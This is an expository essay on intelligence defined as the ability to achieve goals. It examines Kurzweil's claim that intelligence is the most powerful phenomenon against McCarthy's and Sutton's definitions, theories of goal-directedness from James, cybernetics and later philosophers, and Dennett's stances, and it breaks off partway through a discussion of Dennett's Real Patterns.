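# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Kurzweil's claim that it is the most powerful phenomenon in the universe

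## What Kurzweil claimed and how McCarthy and Sutton define intelligence

Intelligence has no single agreed definition. Psychologists have mostly studied it through tests on which people score differently. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) more often call a system intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, gave a one-sentence version of this definition that people in the field still repeat. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. He later added an account of what it means for a system to have a goal. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has made a much bigger claim, usually quoted as "intelligence is the most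 powerful phenomenon in the universe". That claim could be trivial or plainly false, depending on what intelligence and power mean, so it is important to get the wording right first.

### Kurzweil's wording

Kurzweil (2002) gave a clear early version of the claim in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk that the website Edge published on 7 November 2002. He objected to the common view that intelligence is irrelevant to the fate of the cosmos. He called intelligence "a powerful force", predicted that its power would grow exponentially, and proposed that it "will trump cosmology". He immediately narrowed this to trumping "the dumb forces of cosmology", by which he meant matter that follows fairly simple mechanical processes. He was referring to human intelligence, though not necessarily biological, and he thought it would manipulate the laws of nature to get intended results without repealing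 any of them.

He said much the same the next year in a magazine interview, *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003). He complained that cosmologists never give intelligence a role in the future of the universe, and imagined a civilisation that had spread throughout the universe deciding that future. He granted that the universe as a whole is not yet intelligent. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a section titled "Why Intelligence Is More Powerful than Physics".

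By 2012 Kurzweil's emphasis had shifted slightly. In the introduction to *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2012) named the main idea of his three earlier books on technology as the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolution, biological or technological, speeds up and its products grow exponentially in complexity and capability. According to getAbstract's review, the book calls intelligence "the most important phenomenon in the universe". Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) opens with the prediction that people will merge with AI around 2045 and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

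The famous sentence matches none of these exactly. In *CMPUT 609/499*, his slides for a reinforcement learning course, Sutton writes "Intelligence is the most powerful phenomena in the universe", followed by Kurzweil's name and "c 2000" but no book or talk. White and White (2019), in *CMPUT 397 Reinforcement Learning*, slides for a later course at the same university, put the phrase under McCarthy's definition, again with only Kurzweil's name. Both sets of slides have "phenomena" where "phenomenon" is correct, and they share much other text, so the later set was probably copied from the earlier one and adds little evidence that Kurzweil said it. Sutton may have been remembering something Kurzweil said aloud, or summarizing a longer passage.

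These wordings make different claims. The 2002 talk contains a forecast about what intelligence will eventually be able to do, whereas the attributed sentence means that intelligence is already more powerful than anything else that exists. Calling intelligence "important" is a third claim, since someone could think consciousness is the most important thing in the universe while granting that it has never had a physical effect. Of the versions with a firm date, the forecast is the best guide to what Kurzweil was arguing, and it is easier to defend than the attributed sentence.

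### McCarthy's definition

McCarthy wrote *What is Artificial Intelligence?* for laymen, as a series of questions and answers. He deposited the first version as a preprint in February 1998 (McCarthy, 1998) and was still revising the article in November 2007, the date of the version people usually cite. After describing AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the ..." He added that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines.

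The phrases each do some work:

- An "ability" is something a system can do reliably, so one lucky success is not enough.
- To "achieve goals" is to bring about certain outcomes or to keep them in place.
- "In the world" means that the outcomes lie, at least partly, outside the system.
- "The computational part" is the share of the ability that comes from processing information, as opposed to muscle, money or tools.

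McCarthy was less sure of this definition than it sounds on its own. When the questioner asks for a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence, McCarthy answers "Not yet", because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should count as intelligent. He therefore defined intelligence by what it is good for and left open what it consists of. He also refused to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a given machine is intelligent, because he thought intelligence involves many mechanisms and researchers had got computers to carry out only some of them. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively using only mechanisms people already understand.

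McCarthy thought IQ was a poor measure of machines. IQ originally compared the age at which children normally reach a certain score with the age of the child who reached it, so an eight-year-old who scored like a typical ten-year-old had a ratio of 10/8, or an IQ of 125. People's scores correlate with various kinds of success in life, but McCarthy expected a computer's score to be only weakly related to its usefulness. For example, children who can repeat back a long string of digits tend to be strong in other intellectual abilities, perhaps because the task shows how much information they can handle at once, but even a very limited computer can do it easily. He also considered the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, one-sided. A machine that passes should count as intelligent, but one that fails might simply not know enough about people to imitate them.

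McCarthy had tried a different definition in *Defining intelligence* (1983), an older note in his computer files. He doubted that a definition would be very fruitful for AI, which needed to identify mechanisms such as tree search, pattern matching and logical inference and study them separately. But he offered one with two parts. An intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes, or hears from others, about the situation in which it has to act, and good at deciding what to do, assuming that it has goals. He wrote that successful action may demonstrate understanding but is not identical to it. The later definition keeps the goals but doesn't mention understanding, and this omission matters for Kurzweil's claim. Perhaps McCarthy changed his mind, or perhaps he just wanted one sentence for laymen.

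### Sutton's addition

In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) argued that the field neglected its main objective, giving AI systems responsibility for their own decisions. This left open what the decisions are for, a question he took up on 9 July 2016 in a short post, *The Definition of Intelligence*.

Sutton thought McCarthy's sentence one of the best definitions available, and he liked that it makes intelligence a matter of degree. He wrote that this will rightly disappoint people who want some ultimate "true intelligence". He thought the word "goals" needed explaining. In his view, the question of how to tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to have one is badly put, because having a goal is a relation between the system and an observer, not a property of the system alone. A system achieves goals, for a given observer, if it is "more usefully understood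 in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

Here "outcomes" are the results a system tends to bring about, and "mechanisms" are its parts and the laws they obey. A description in terms of either can be used to predict what the system will do. "Usefully" makes the test practical, since Sutton explains understanding as being able to predict and control. "More" makes it a comparison, so both descriptions can be correct at once. A thermostat can therefore have a goal for the householder and none for the person who repairs it. Having a goal is observer-relative, which means it is true of a system only in relation to someone who describes or predicts it. Sutton borrowed the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

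He has kept to this view, with changes of wording. In a journal commentary, *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2020) repeated the definition in its two parts. On a slide in *Creating Human-level AI*, he wrote more bluntly that intelligence is "in the eyes of the beholder, not in the thing itself". His combined version leaves out McCarthy's "in the world". In a talk abstract, Sutton (2023) replaced "computational" with "domain-independent", which is narrower because it covers only the part of the ability that carries over from one kind of task to another. It would leave out a chess player's memorised openings, even though using them is certainly computation. In a discussion of intelligence in September 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that "the problem is to understand your world", which sounds rather like the half of McCarthy's 1983 note that the later definition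 dropped.

### Goal, environment, policy and reward

Sutton's field describes this in terms of goals, environments and policies. For example, a nurse's goal might be to reach her ward by seven every morning. Her environment is everything outside her that she acts on and receives information from, such as the roads, the weather, the buses and her bicycle. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose her next action from what she has observed. She might cycle if it is dry, take the bus if it rains, and leave fifteen minutes earlier if there is ice.

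Reward is a number that a system receives over time, and the system is meant to maximise its long-run total. Suppose the nurse gets 1 point for each punctual arrival and loses 0.01 for every minute she spends travelling or working on her bicycle. A punctual morning with a thirty-minute ride is then worth 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Spending half an hour on Sunday mending the brakes loses her 0.30 and earns nothing that day, but it raises her total if it prevents a single late arrival. This is why, as Sutton explains, predictions of later reward guide action better than immediate reward does.

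The nurse is also a goal-seeking system, one that tends to reach or keep a certain outcome by different routes when circumstances differ. If the bicycle breaks, she takes the bus. A colleague who has no idea how she travels can still use an outcome-based description to predict where she will be at seven. Predicting the same thing from her muscles and nerve cells would be much harder.

Goals and rewards are not obviously the same thing. Sutton (2023) proposes that goals are "well formulated" as maximising a number received from outside. The nurse receives no such number, so whoever describes her has to supply it. The number also treats a hundred minutes of travel as exactly as bad as one late arrival, a trade-off she may never have considered. An engineer often does give a learning machine its number, so one might say that the machine has its goal whoever is looking. That is in tension with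 Sutton's remarks about the beholder. He partly answers this in a list of principles that includes the one about reward, where he asks readers to take "is" as short for "is well thought of as". On that reading, he recommends reward as a good way to think about goals and leaves open whether it is what goals really are.

### Why the definition bears on the claim

On his course slide, Sutton pairs Kurzweil's sentence with the goal-based definition. The pairing makes sense because Sutton explains the phenomenon as the fact that the universe contains systems "well thought of as goal-seeking systems". These systems bring about particular outcomes, and people predict them best by asking what those outcomes are. On this reading, the candidate for most powerful phenomenon is the existence of such systems, rather than a force like gravity or some special stuff in brains.

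If intelligence is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, most of the argument for Kurzweil's claim about power is already made, because that ability is also one ordinary meaning of "power". Other things being equal, a more intelligent system gets more of what it is after. Other definitions would leave him more to prove. If intelligence were what an IQ test measures, Kurzweil would also have to show that high scores lead to large changes in the world, and McCarthy thought that for machines the link between scores and usefulness was weak. Kurzweil would need a further argument too if intelligence were a kind of understanding, since an astronomer can understand the path of an approaching comet perfectly and have no way to move it.

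Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals makes Kurzweil's claim easier to defend but less informative, since part of it becomes true by definition. The rest still needs an argument. McCarthy counts only the computational part of the ability, so an astronomer with no rocket may be extremely intelligent and still be unable to stop a comet. It is even harder to show that intelligence is the "most powerful" phenomenon. If power means the ability to achieve goals, gravity can't be included in the comparison, because giving it a goal doesn't help anyone predict how a rock falls. If power means energy output, any star has more of it than every brain on Earth. Kurzweil needs a sense of power that applies to both minds and physical forces and doesn't settle in advance which has more.

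Kurzweil's claim also has to be about what intelligence can do at its highest levels, or could do later, which is how he put it in 2002. This is because Sutton counts thermostats, chess programs and corporations among the things that achieve goals to various degrees, and a thermostat has little power.

I don't think Sutton's addition weakens Kurzweil's claim much, even though something that depends on an observer may seem a poor candidate for the most powerful phenomenon in the universe.

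A dam holds back a river whether one describes its builders by their plans or by their neurons. The only thing that depends on the observer is which description best predicts that a dam will appear there.

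## Fixed ends and varied means as the mark of goal-seeking

Sutton's definition doesn't specify when a system's outcomes become a better guide to it than its mechanisms. In 1890, the American psychologist and philosopher William James offered a good test, which is to put an obstacle in the system's way. If the system still reaches the same result by another route, as the nurse does when her bicycle breaks, the outcome is the better guide. Engineers and philosophers later tried to turn this idea into an exact definition of goal-seeking, but *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) reports that they never reached a consensus. Much of the difficulty has come from the example of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

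### James's frog and Sutton's thermostat

In the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, James described how iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he soon climbs it. Air bubbles at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. Under an upturned jar full of water, they stay lodged against the glass, although moving a short way down would free them. A frog under the jar also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass, it explores, goes back down and gets out under the rim.

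James concluded that the mark of a mind is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". *Introduction to William James* connects this criterion to his disagreement with Herbert Spencer, who had defined life as the adjustment of inner relations to outer ones. James thought this made the mind too passive, because an animal brings its own interests to its surroundings and doesn't merely fit itself to them.

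James knew that the criterion was hard to apply. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists argued that mere machinery couldn't do this, since a trigger on a double-barreled gun that fails to fire its own barrel doesn't fire the other one instead. James reported the argument without endorsing it. He also pointed out that blinking at a cinder suits its purpose just as well as running for a train does, so an observer might not be able to tell which involves a conscious plan. The criterion is therefore much better evidence of a goal than of a conscious mind. Evidence of a goal is enough for McCarthy's definition, which doesn't mention consciousness.

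Sutton adopted this criterion in "Mind is About Information", a note dated 19 November 2001. He called varying means to achieve fixed ends the heart of purpose, and identified it with what AI researchers call "generate and test", producing possible actions and keeping those that work. He also applied mental words to very simple things, calling a thermostat "slightly mindlike" because it turns the temperature of a house into a small movement of metal, which tips a drop of mercury and so lights the furnace.

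The thermostat, however, is a better example of processing information than of varying means. It has only one means, the furnace, and varies only when to use it. If the furnace breaks down, the thermostat has no other way to heat the house.

In 2001 Sutton wrote as if purpose were a feature of how a system behaves, and he did not mention the observer he brought in later. The two views are fairly compatible. Whether the frog gets out from under the jar is a fact about the frog, and an observer gains by predicting that outcome because frogs reliably do get out.

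### Purpose as feedback

A physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer made the first influential attempt at an exact account of goal-seeking. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose.

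Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement leads to no final state. A gun has no purpose built into the way it works, since people can fire it at random, but a torpedo that homes in on its target does.

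Such a torpedo picks up sound from a ship, and its circuits measure the error, which is the difference between the direction of the sound and the torpedo's heading. The rudder turns to reduce the error, the turn changes the direction from which the sound arrives, and the circuits measure the new error. Engineers call this loop feedback because what the torpedo does affects what it receives next. The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error, whereas positive feedback would add to it.

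Suppose the torpedo starts 40 degrees off course and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 60 degrees off on the other side, then 90 degrees off on the first side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. It counts in favour of their account that it explains a characteristic way purposeful acts go wrong as well as how they succeed.

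It also removes an old objection to talk of purposes, that a purpose would have to cause something that happened before it. The error a moment earlier causes each turn of the rudder, not the later sinking of the ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also recognised purposeful acts with no feedback during the act. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so it needs signals from the frog only before it strikes. The researchers reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled throughout by the remaining error relative to the goal. People often summarise their account as equating purpose with feedback, which is not quite accurate.

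"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks systems with feedback that predict above those that only follow. An amoeba moves towards the source it is reacting to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict both the target's path and the stone's. The paper suggests that people might be capable of much higher orders of prediction than other mammals. The order of prediction gives a rough scale for the part of goal-seeking that McCarthy would call computational.

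The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The essay had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor noted that a static object would then be "behaving" whenever things moved around it. He also complained that the essay left "correlation" undefined. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and everything that stops moving ends up in some relation to something. A stone that rolls into a ditch would then have the ditch as its goal. Taylor suspected that people find goals in machines only by reading their own purposes into them.

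In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human driver or a set of sensors and controls was steering. They also pointed out that a weapon may be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer never intended that. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine's goal is just its designer's goal, but it is less help with the stone.

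Taylor's own account of purpose relied on belief and desire, both broadly defined. This is close to Perry's older view, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, that an action is purposeful when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. Such an account would exclude the stone, which expects nothing, but it would also require us to decide what a torpedo believes before we could say whether it has a goal.

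### Plasticity and persistence

The stone in the ditch shows that a definition has to say which of a system's many final states is its goal. Later philosophers answered that the goal is the outcome that stays the same while other things change. A stone that starts on another slope will end up in another ditch, so by this test the ditch is not its goal.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes two properties that philosophers have used to define it. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it on course for the outcome. It only has to do this within a certain range of disturbances; a torpedo, for example, can't compensate for having no fuel. In the 1950s Richard Braithwaite concentrated on plasticity,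 and Ernest Nagel later required both. Gerd Sommerhoff gave a related analysis in terms of "directive correlation", which means roughly that the system's behaviour matches its circumstances and would have matched them had they been different. These definitions all avoid words like "goal" and "intention" because they were meant to explain purpose only in terms of causes and effects.

Lee and McShea turned both properties into measurements. Their formula for persistence is

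P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores about 0 and one that never takes a wrong step scores 1. For plasticity they plotted the distance that a system travels against its starting distance from the goal, and divided 1 by the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. One that travels two extra metres for every extra metre of starting distance scores 0.5.

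Lee and McShea tried this on the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings of its movement in a channel along which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily. The bacteria swim in a straight line, then tumble into a random new direction, and they swim for longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Their persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel. As R was 0.5, this means that only about 52 in every 100 moves went the right way. Their plasticity was much higher, 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another, though Lee and McShea could include only the bacteria that reached the line.

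Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence at moderate distances from the source ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and it was higher once the person was near enough to feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.18. They warn against concluding anything about bacteria and people from such different tasks. But the results suggest that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that both come in degrees, as McCarthy and Sutton thought intelligence does.

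### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if knocked away it comes back. It seems to be both plastic and persistent, yet few people would say it has a goal. In a bowl of thick syrup, where it couldn't overshoot, it would score a perfect 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures, well above the bacteria. Lee and McShea avoid this result only because they apply the measures to systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

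Nagel addressed this problem by considering how a system works internally. When the target ship moves, the angle of the sound changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond to one another until the rudder has turned far enough. The ball has no parts that interact in this way. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished systems that follow an internal program from those that only obey natural laws. Both proposals exclude the ball, but they give up one of the main attractions of James's test, which is that it can be applied without knowing how the frog works.

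The 1943 essay might exclude the ball for a different reason. The essay counts behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, and the ball has only the energy somebody gave it by lifting it. This isn't very convincing, because somebody had to charge the torpedo's batteries too.

James's own test works better. If a ridge is glued across the side of the bowl, the ball will stop behind it, like the bubble under the jar, while a frog would go round. The test is quite demanding, because a system can steer towards a target and still fail it. A torpedo that always turns towards the sound of its target will run straight into a harbour wall. If negative feedback only ever reduced the frog's distance from the surface, the frog would keep its nose against the glass, because to get out it has to move away from the air for a while.

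| | Ball in a bowl | Simple homing torpedo | Frog under a jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end from many starting points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns to its course after a small disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects its error by negative feedback | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Has parts that respond to one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a way round an obstacle | No | No | Yes |

The "arguably" is there because a curved bowl pushes the ball back harder the further the ball is from the bottom, so in a sense the error, which is that distance, does control the movement, although nothing measures it.

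Sutton's test gives a less clear answer. *Goal-directedness*, an online essay, observes that talking about what a ball "wants" adds nothing when the ball is falling straight down. But when a ball is rattling around a bowl, predicting that it will finish at the bottom is much easier than calculating its path. If usefulness is the test, the ball probably does have a goal in a very weak sense, over a very narrow range of circumstances. That seems acceptable for a definition that already includes thermostats, though the ball lacks almost everything that makes goal-seeking impressive.

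### Missing goals, rival goals and failed pursuits

Suppose a woman spends a summer looking for a unicorn. Her goal explains where she goes, yet no unicorn sends back signals to correct her course. Israel Scheffler raised this objection to feedback accounts in 1959, using the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone as examples. A natural reply is that the signal comes from comparing each animal she meets with her idea of what a unicorn looks like. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that a system's internal representation of its goal determines what the goal is. This proposal works well for people, but Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have such representations, and he is probably right that it can't be a complete account.

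Impossible goals are harder to account for. Mathematicians have proved that no one can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, but someone might still try. Douglas Ehring complained that Nagel's theory leaves such people out, since it requires a system to be capable of reaching its goal. A friend could still predict what she will do tomorrow from her goal, but the prediction would rest on her beliefs and desires, since she doesn't tend to bring about any particular outcome.

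Scheffler also described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It might be waiting for a mouse, but it would look the same if it were waiting for something else. The usual reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. But it would also go for a bowl of cream, and nobody thinks it is crouching there to get cream. A better experiment would be to block the hole. If the cat wanders off, the mouse was probably what kept it there, because the hole has nothing to do with cream. Interventions like this usually rule out some possible goals, though they may never leave only one. Formal tests that compare probabilities or causes can make the comparison more precise.

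Then there is failure. The torpedo that corrects too strongly never hits anything, but surely it is still chasing the ship. A definition based only on successes would deny this. The obvious repair is to say that a system has a goal if it would reach it were nothing in the way. Tugby shows how hard it is to make this precise:

- Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would then never catch one, even though it really was waiting for a mouse until that moment.
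- A bird of prey that always misjudges its attack, and wounds its victims without killing them, behaves just as it would if wounding were its goal.
- If "nothing in the way" means that nothing stops the system from succeeding, then the repaired definition amounts to saying that it will succeed unless it doesn't.

Philosophers ran into the same difficulties when they tried to define ordinary dispositions, such as fragility, by what a thing would do if struck. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property in its own right, perhaps a kind of power, which explains why such statements about what would happen are true when they are. He may be right, but this wouldn't help anyone find out whether a particular system has a goal. To find that out, it is enough to specify the outcome and the range of obstacles and see how the system copes, as engineers do with torpedoes. The counterexamples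 that seriously trouble an exact definition are only a minor problem for this kind of practical test.

Giving up can also be evidence of goal-seeking. One of Barandiaran and Rama's minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, is that it ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. The system may recognise success and move on, keep trying, or abandon the attempt coherently. Unlike the ball, a cat can abandon an attempt, and if it leaves when someone blocks the mousehole, it meets this requirement without having caught anything.

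### Cells and tissues

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, applies a version of James's test to living things much simpler than frogs, and to their parts. He is one of the main supporters of "cognition all the way down", a view that, according to *Looking for keys in model organisms*, treats the parts of biological systems as agents with some kind of cognition. Much of his laboratory's work is on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice.

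*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin's 2022 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers put planarians in barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. The planarians' heads burst, but the worms grew new ones that barium didn't harm. They did this by turning a very small number of genes up or down, although, as far as Levin knows, their ancestors never had to cope with barium. He pictures this as movement through a space in which each point is a possible pattern of gene activity. The worm has to reach a point where its head works again, just as the frog has to reach the air. He also suggests judging a system's intelligence partly by whether it can temporarily move away from its goal to reach it, as a dog does when it goes round a fence to get something on the other side.

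The worms seem to meet James's criterion, since they end up with a working head by an unusual route, but it is less clear that they search for that route. Perhaps the barium sets off a general stress response that evolved to deal with other poisons and happens to work here. In that case the worm would be more like the snake, which strikes without correcting itself, than like the frog exploring the jar. Either process could produce the same final result, so researchers would need to follow the gene activity over time to see whether the worms try changes that fail.

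Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of how efficient such searches are. They divide the effort a random walk would need to reach the goal by the effort the organism needs, and take the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times as efficient.

Suppose a worm has to find the one right setting of 20 genes, each of which it can turn up, turn down or leave alone. There are 3²⁰ settings, or about 3.5 billion. A search that picks settings at random, a simple stand-in for a random walk, would need about that many tries on average. If the worm manages it in 1,000 tries, it is about 3.5 million times as efficient and scores 6.5. Now suppose only 10 of the genes could have made a difference. There are then 59,049 settings, and the worm's 1,000 tries give a score of only 1.8.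 The worm has done the same thing in both cases, so its score partly reflects how many alternatives the scientist chose to count.

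## Describing a system by its outcomes and by its mechanism

The flatworm's score depends partly on how the scientist describes its task. Sutton made a broader claim in his 2016 post, that whether a system has a goal depends on whether an observer finds its outcomes a more useful guide than its mechanisms, so having a goal is "not really a property of the system itself." Whether this makes goals any less real depends on what "useful" involves.

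The first of Sutton's two examples is a thermostat, which has a goal from the homeowner's point of view but not from the repairman's. The homeowner can predict her living room's temperature by reading the dial and change it by turning the dial. The repairman usually sees the thermostat only when it has stopped working, and then he has to think about wires and contacts.

The other example is a chess program. A weak player who knows nothing about how it works does best to assume that it is trying to checkmate her. The person who wrote it may do better by working out its moves from its rules, provided it doesn't look very far ahead. Suppose it considers only its own next move and the reply. It will take an undefended pawn even if this lets its opponent trap its queen two moves later. Someone who assumes the program will do whatever helps it win won't expect it to take the pawn, but the programmer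 can predict that it will and offer the pawn on purpose.

The homeowner and the repairman mainly differ in what they want from the thermostat. At home, the repairman presumably relies on his own dial, although he knows as much about wiring as he does at work. The weak player and the programmer both want to win, but differ in what they know. So whether a system has a goal, in Sutton's sense, depends on the observer's purposes as well as her knowledge.

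### A thermostat in cold weather

Suppose the homeowner sets her thermostat to 20°C. Her heater gives at most 6 kW, and the house loses 200 W for every degree by which it is warmer inside than outside. The heat needed to keep it at 20°C is therefore

heat needed = 200 W × (20 − outside temperature)

When it is 0°C outside, the house needs 4 kW, which the thermostat supplies by running the heater two-thirds of the time. At −10°C it needs 6 kW, so the heater never switches off. At −15°C it needs 7 kW, which is more than the heater can produce. The house then cools to 15°C, where it is 6,000 / 200 = 30 degrees warmer than the air outside and loses only 6 kW.

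| Outside | Heat needed for 20°C | Prediction from "it keeps the house at 20" | Prediction from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | None | 20°C | About 25°C |
| 10°C | 2 kW | 20°C | 20°C |
| 0°C | 4 kW | 20°C | 20°C |
| −10°C | 6 kW | 20°C | 20°C |
| −15°C | 7 kW | 20°C | 15°C |

The outcome-based description, "it keeps the house at 20", is correct whenever the outside temperature is between −10°C and 20°C, and using it requires no knowledge of heating. It would work equally well for a house with thicker walls and a gas boiler, whereas the mechanistic description would need new figures. It also remains correct when something unexpected happens. If ten guests arrive on a freezing evening and give off 1 kW of body heat between them, the thermostat cuts the heater's average output from 4 kW to 3 kW, and the house stays at 20°C as the homeowner predicted.

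The description "it keeps the house at 20" fails without warning. It doesn't show that the heater can't keep up below −10°C, so a homeowner who has known only mild winters could have a perfect record of predictions and no reason to expect trouble. On the coldest night, she might say that the thermostat is still trying to reach 20°C. This would correctly predict that the heater will stay on, but not that the house will settle at 15°C. She would also need to know the mechanism to work out the effect of an open window. If the window doubles the heat loss to 400 W per degree, the heater can keep up only when it is at least 5°C outside.

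The mechanistic description also omits something. It includes the figure 20 as the temperature at which a switch opens, but doesn't show that this number would stay the same if the homeowner replaced the heater and insulated the walls. That fact matters most to her if she is buying a new boiler and wants to know how warm her house will be.

### Dennett's three stances

Sutton took the idea from Dennett, who had also used a chess-playing computer to explain it. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of predicting the computer's moves, which he called stances.

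Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought this would work in principle for a chess computer but would take a hopeless amount of labour. People mostly use this stance when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that a computer full of flood water won't start.

Someone taking the design stance assumes that each part works as designed. A programmer can predict the computer's reply by following the program's instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. A later essay, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by glancing at the outside, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

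From the intentional stance, one also assumes the design is good and asks what a rational agent with the machine's goals and information would do. For example, Dennett imagined an opponent wondering whether the chess computer knows about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, since this might affect its best move.

Each further assumption saves work but adds a way to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional-stance prediction can fail even if the machine works as designed, because the design may be poor, as in the chess program that takes the pawn. Similarly, nothing in the house with the thermostat has broken at −15°C. The homeowner wrongly assumes that the heater is powerful enough for the weather, while a heating engineer using the design stance could tell from its rated power that it isn't.

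*True Believers* explains how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thought this worked for people almost all the time, for most other mammals, and even for clams. It can also help with lightning. An electrician told Dennett that he could protect a water pump by giving lightning a more obvious path to the ground, because lightning always wants the best path but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

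Dennett's three stances don't correspond exactly to Sutton's two kinds of description. The physical stance is clearly mechanistic, and so is following a program line by line. But someone who predicts what an alarm clock will do from its purpose is using its outcome, without crediting the clock with beliefs. The homeowner treats her thermostat similarly. Sutton's test is therefore easier to pass than Dennett's, because a system only has to bring about some result reliably. Beliefs become important when a system is mistaken. If the nurse who means to reach her ward by seven wrongly thinks it is her day off, anyone predicting her behavior from her goal alone will get it wrong.

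In a short note, *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, McCarthy (1990) presented the design stance as a complement to the other two stances in Dennett's scheme.

### Whether the pattern is really there

Sutton's view is very close to Dennett's in *Intentional Systems*, and closer to it than to Dennett's later position. In that paper, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. He called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, and neither right nor wrong in itself. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he admitted that his wording had sometimes suggested that a creature could have beliefs for one observer and none for a cleverer one, and he wanted to discourage this reading. He held that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is "perfectly objective".

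*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) contains the fullest defence of the later position. It starts with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program drew them all, printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five thick black bars. Dennett had the program get some dots wrong at random, many more in some pictures than in others.

Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Each exception takes about 10 bits, because 10 bits are enough to number 1,024 positions, so the list takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of the 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than sending the whole picture, but a more efficient code could do it in about 730. In the noisiest picture the bars have disappeared,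 so sending the rule for them saves nothing.

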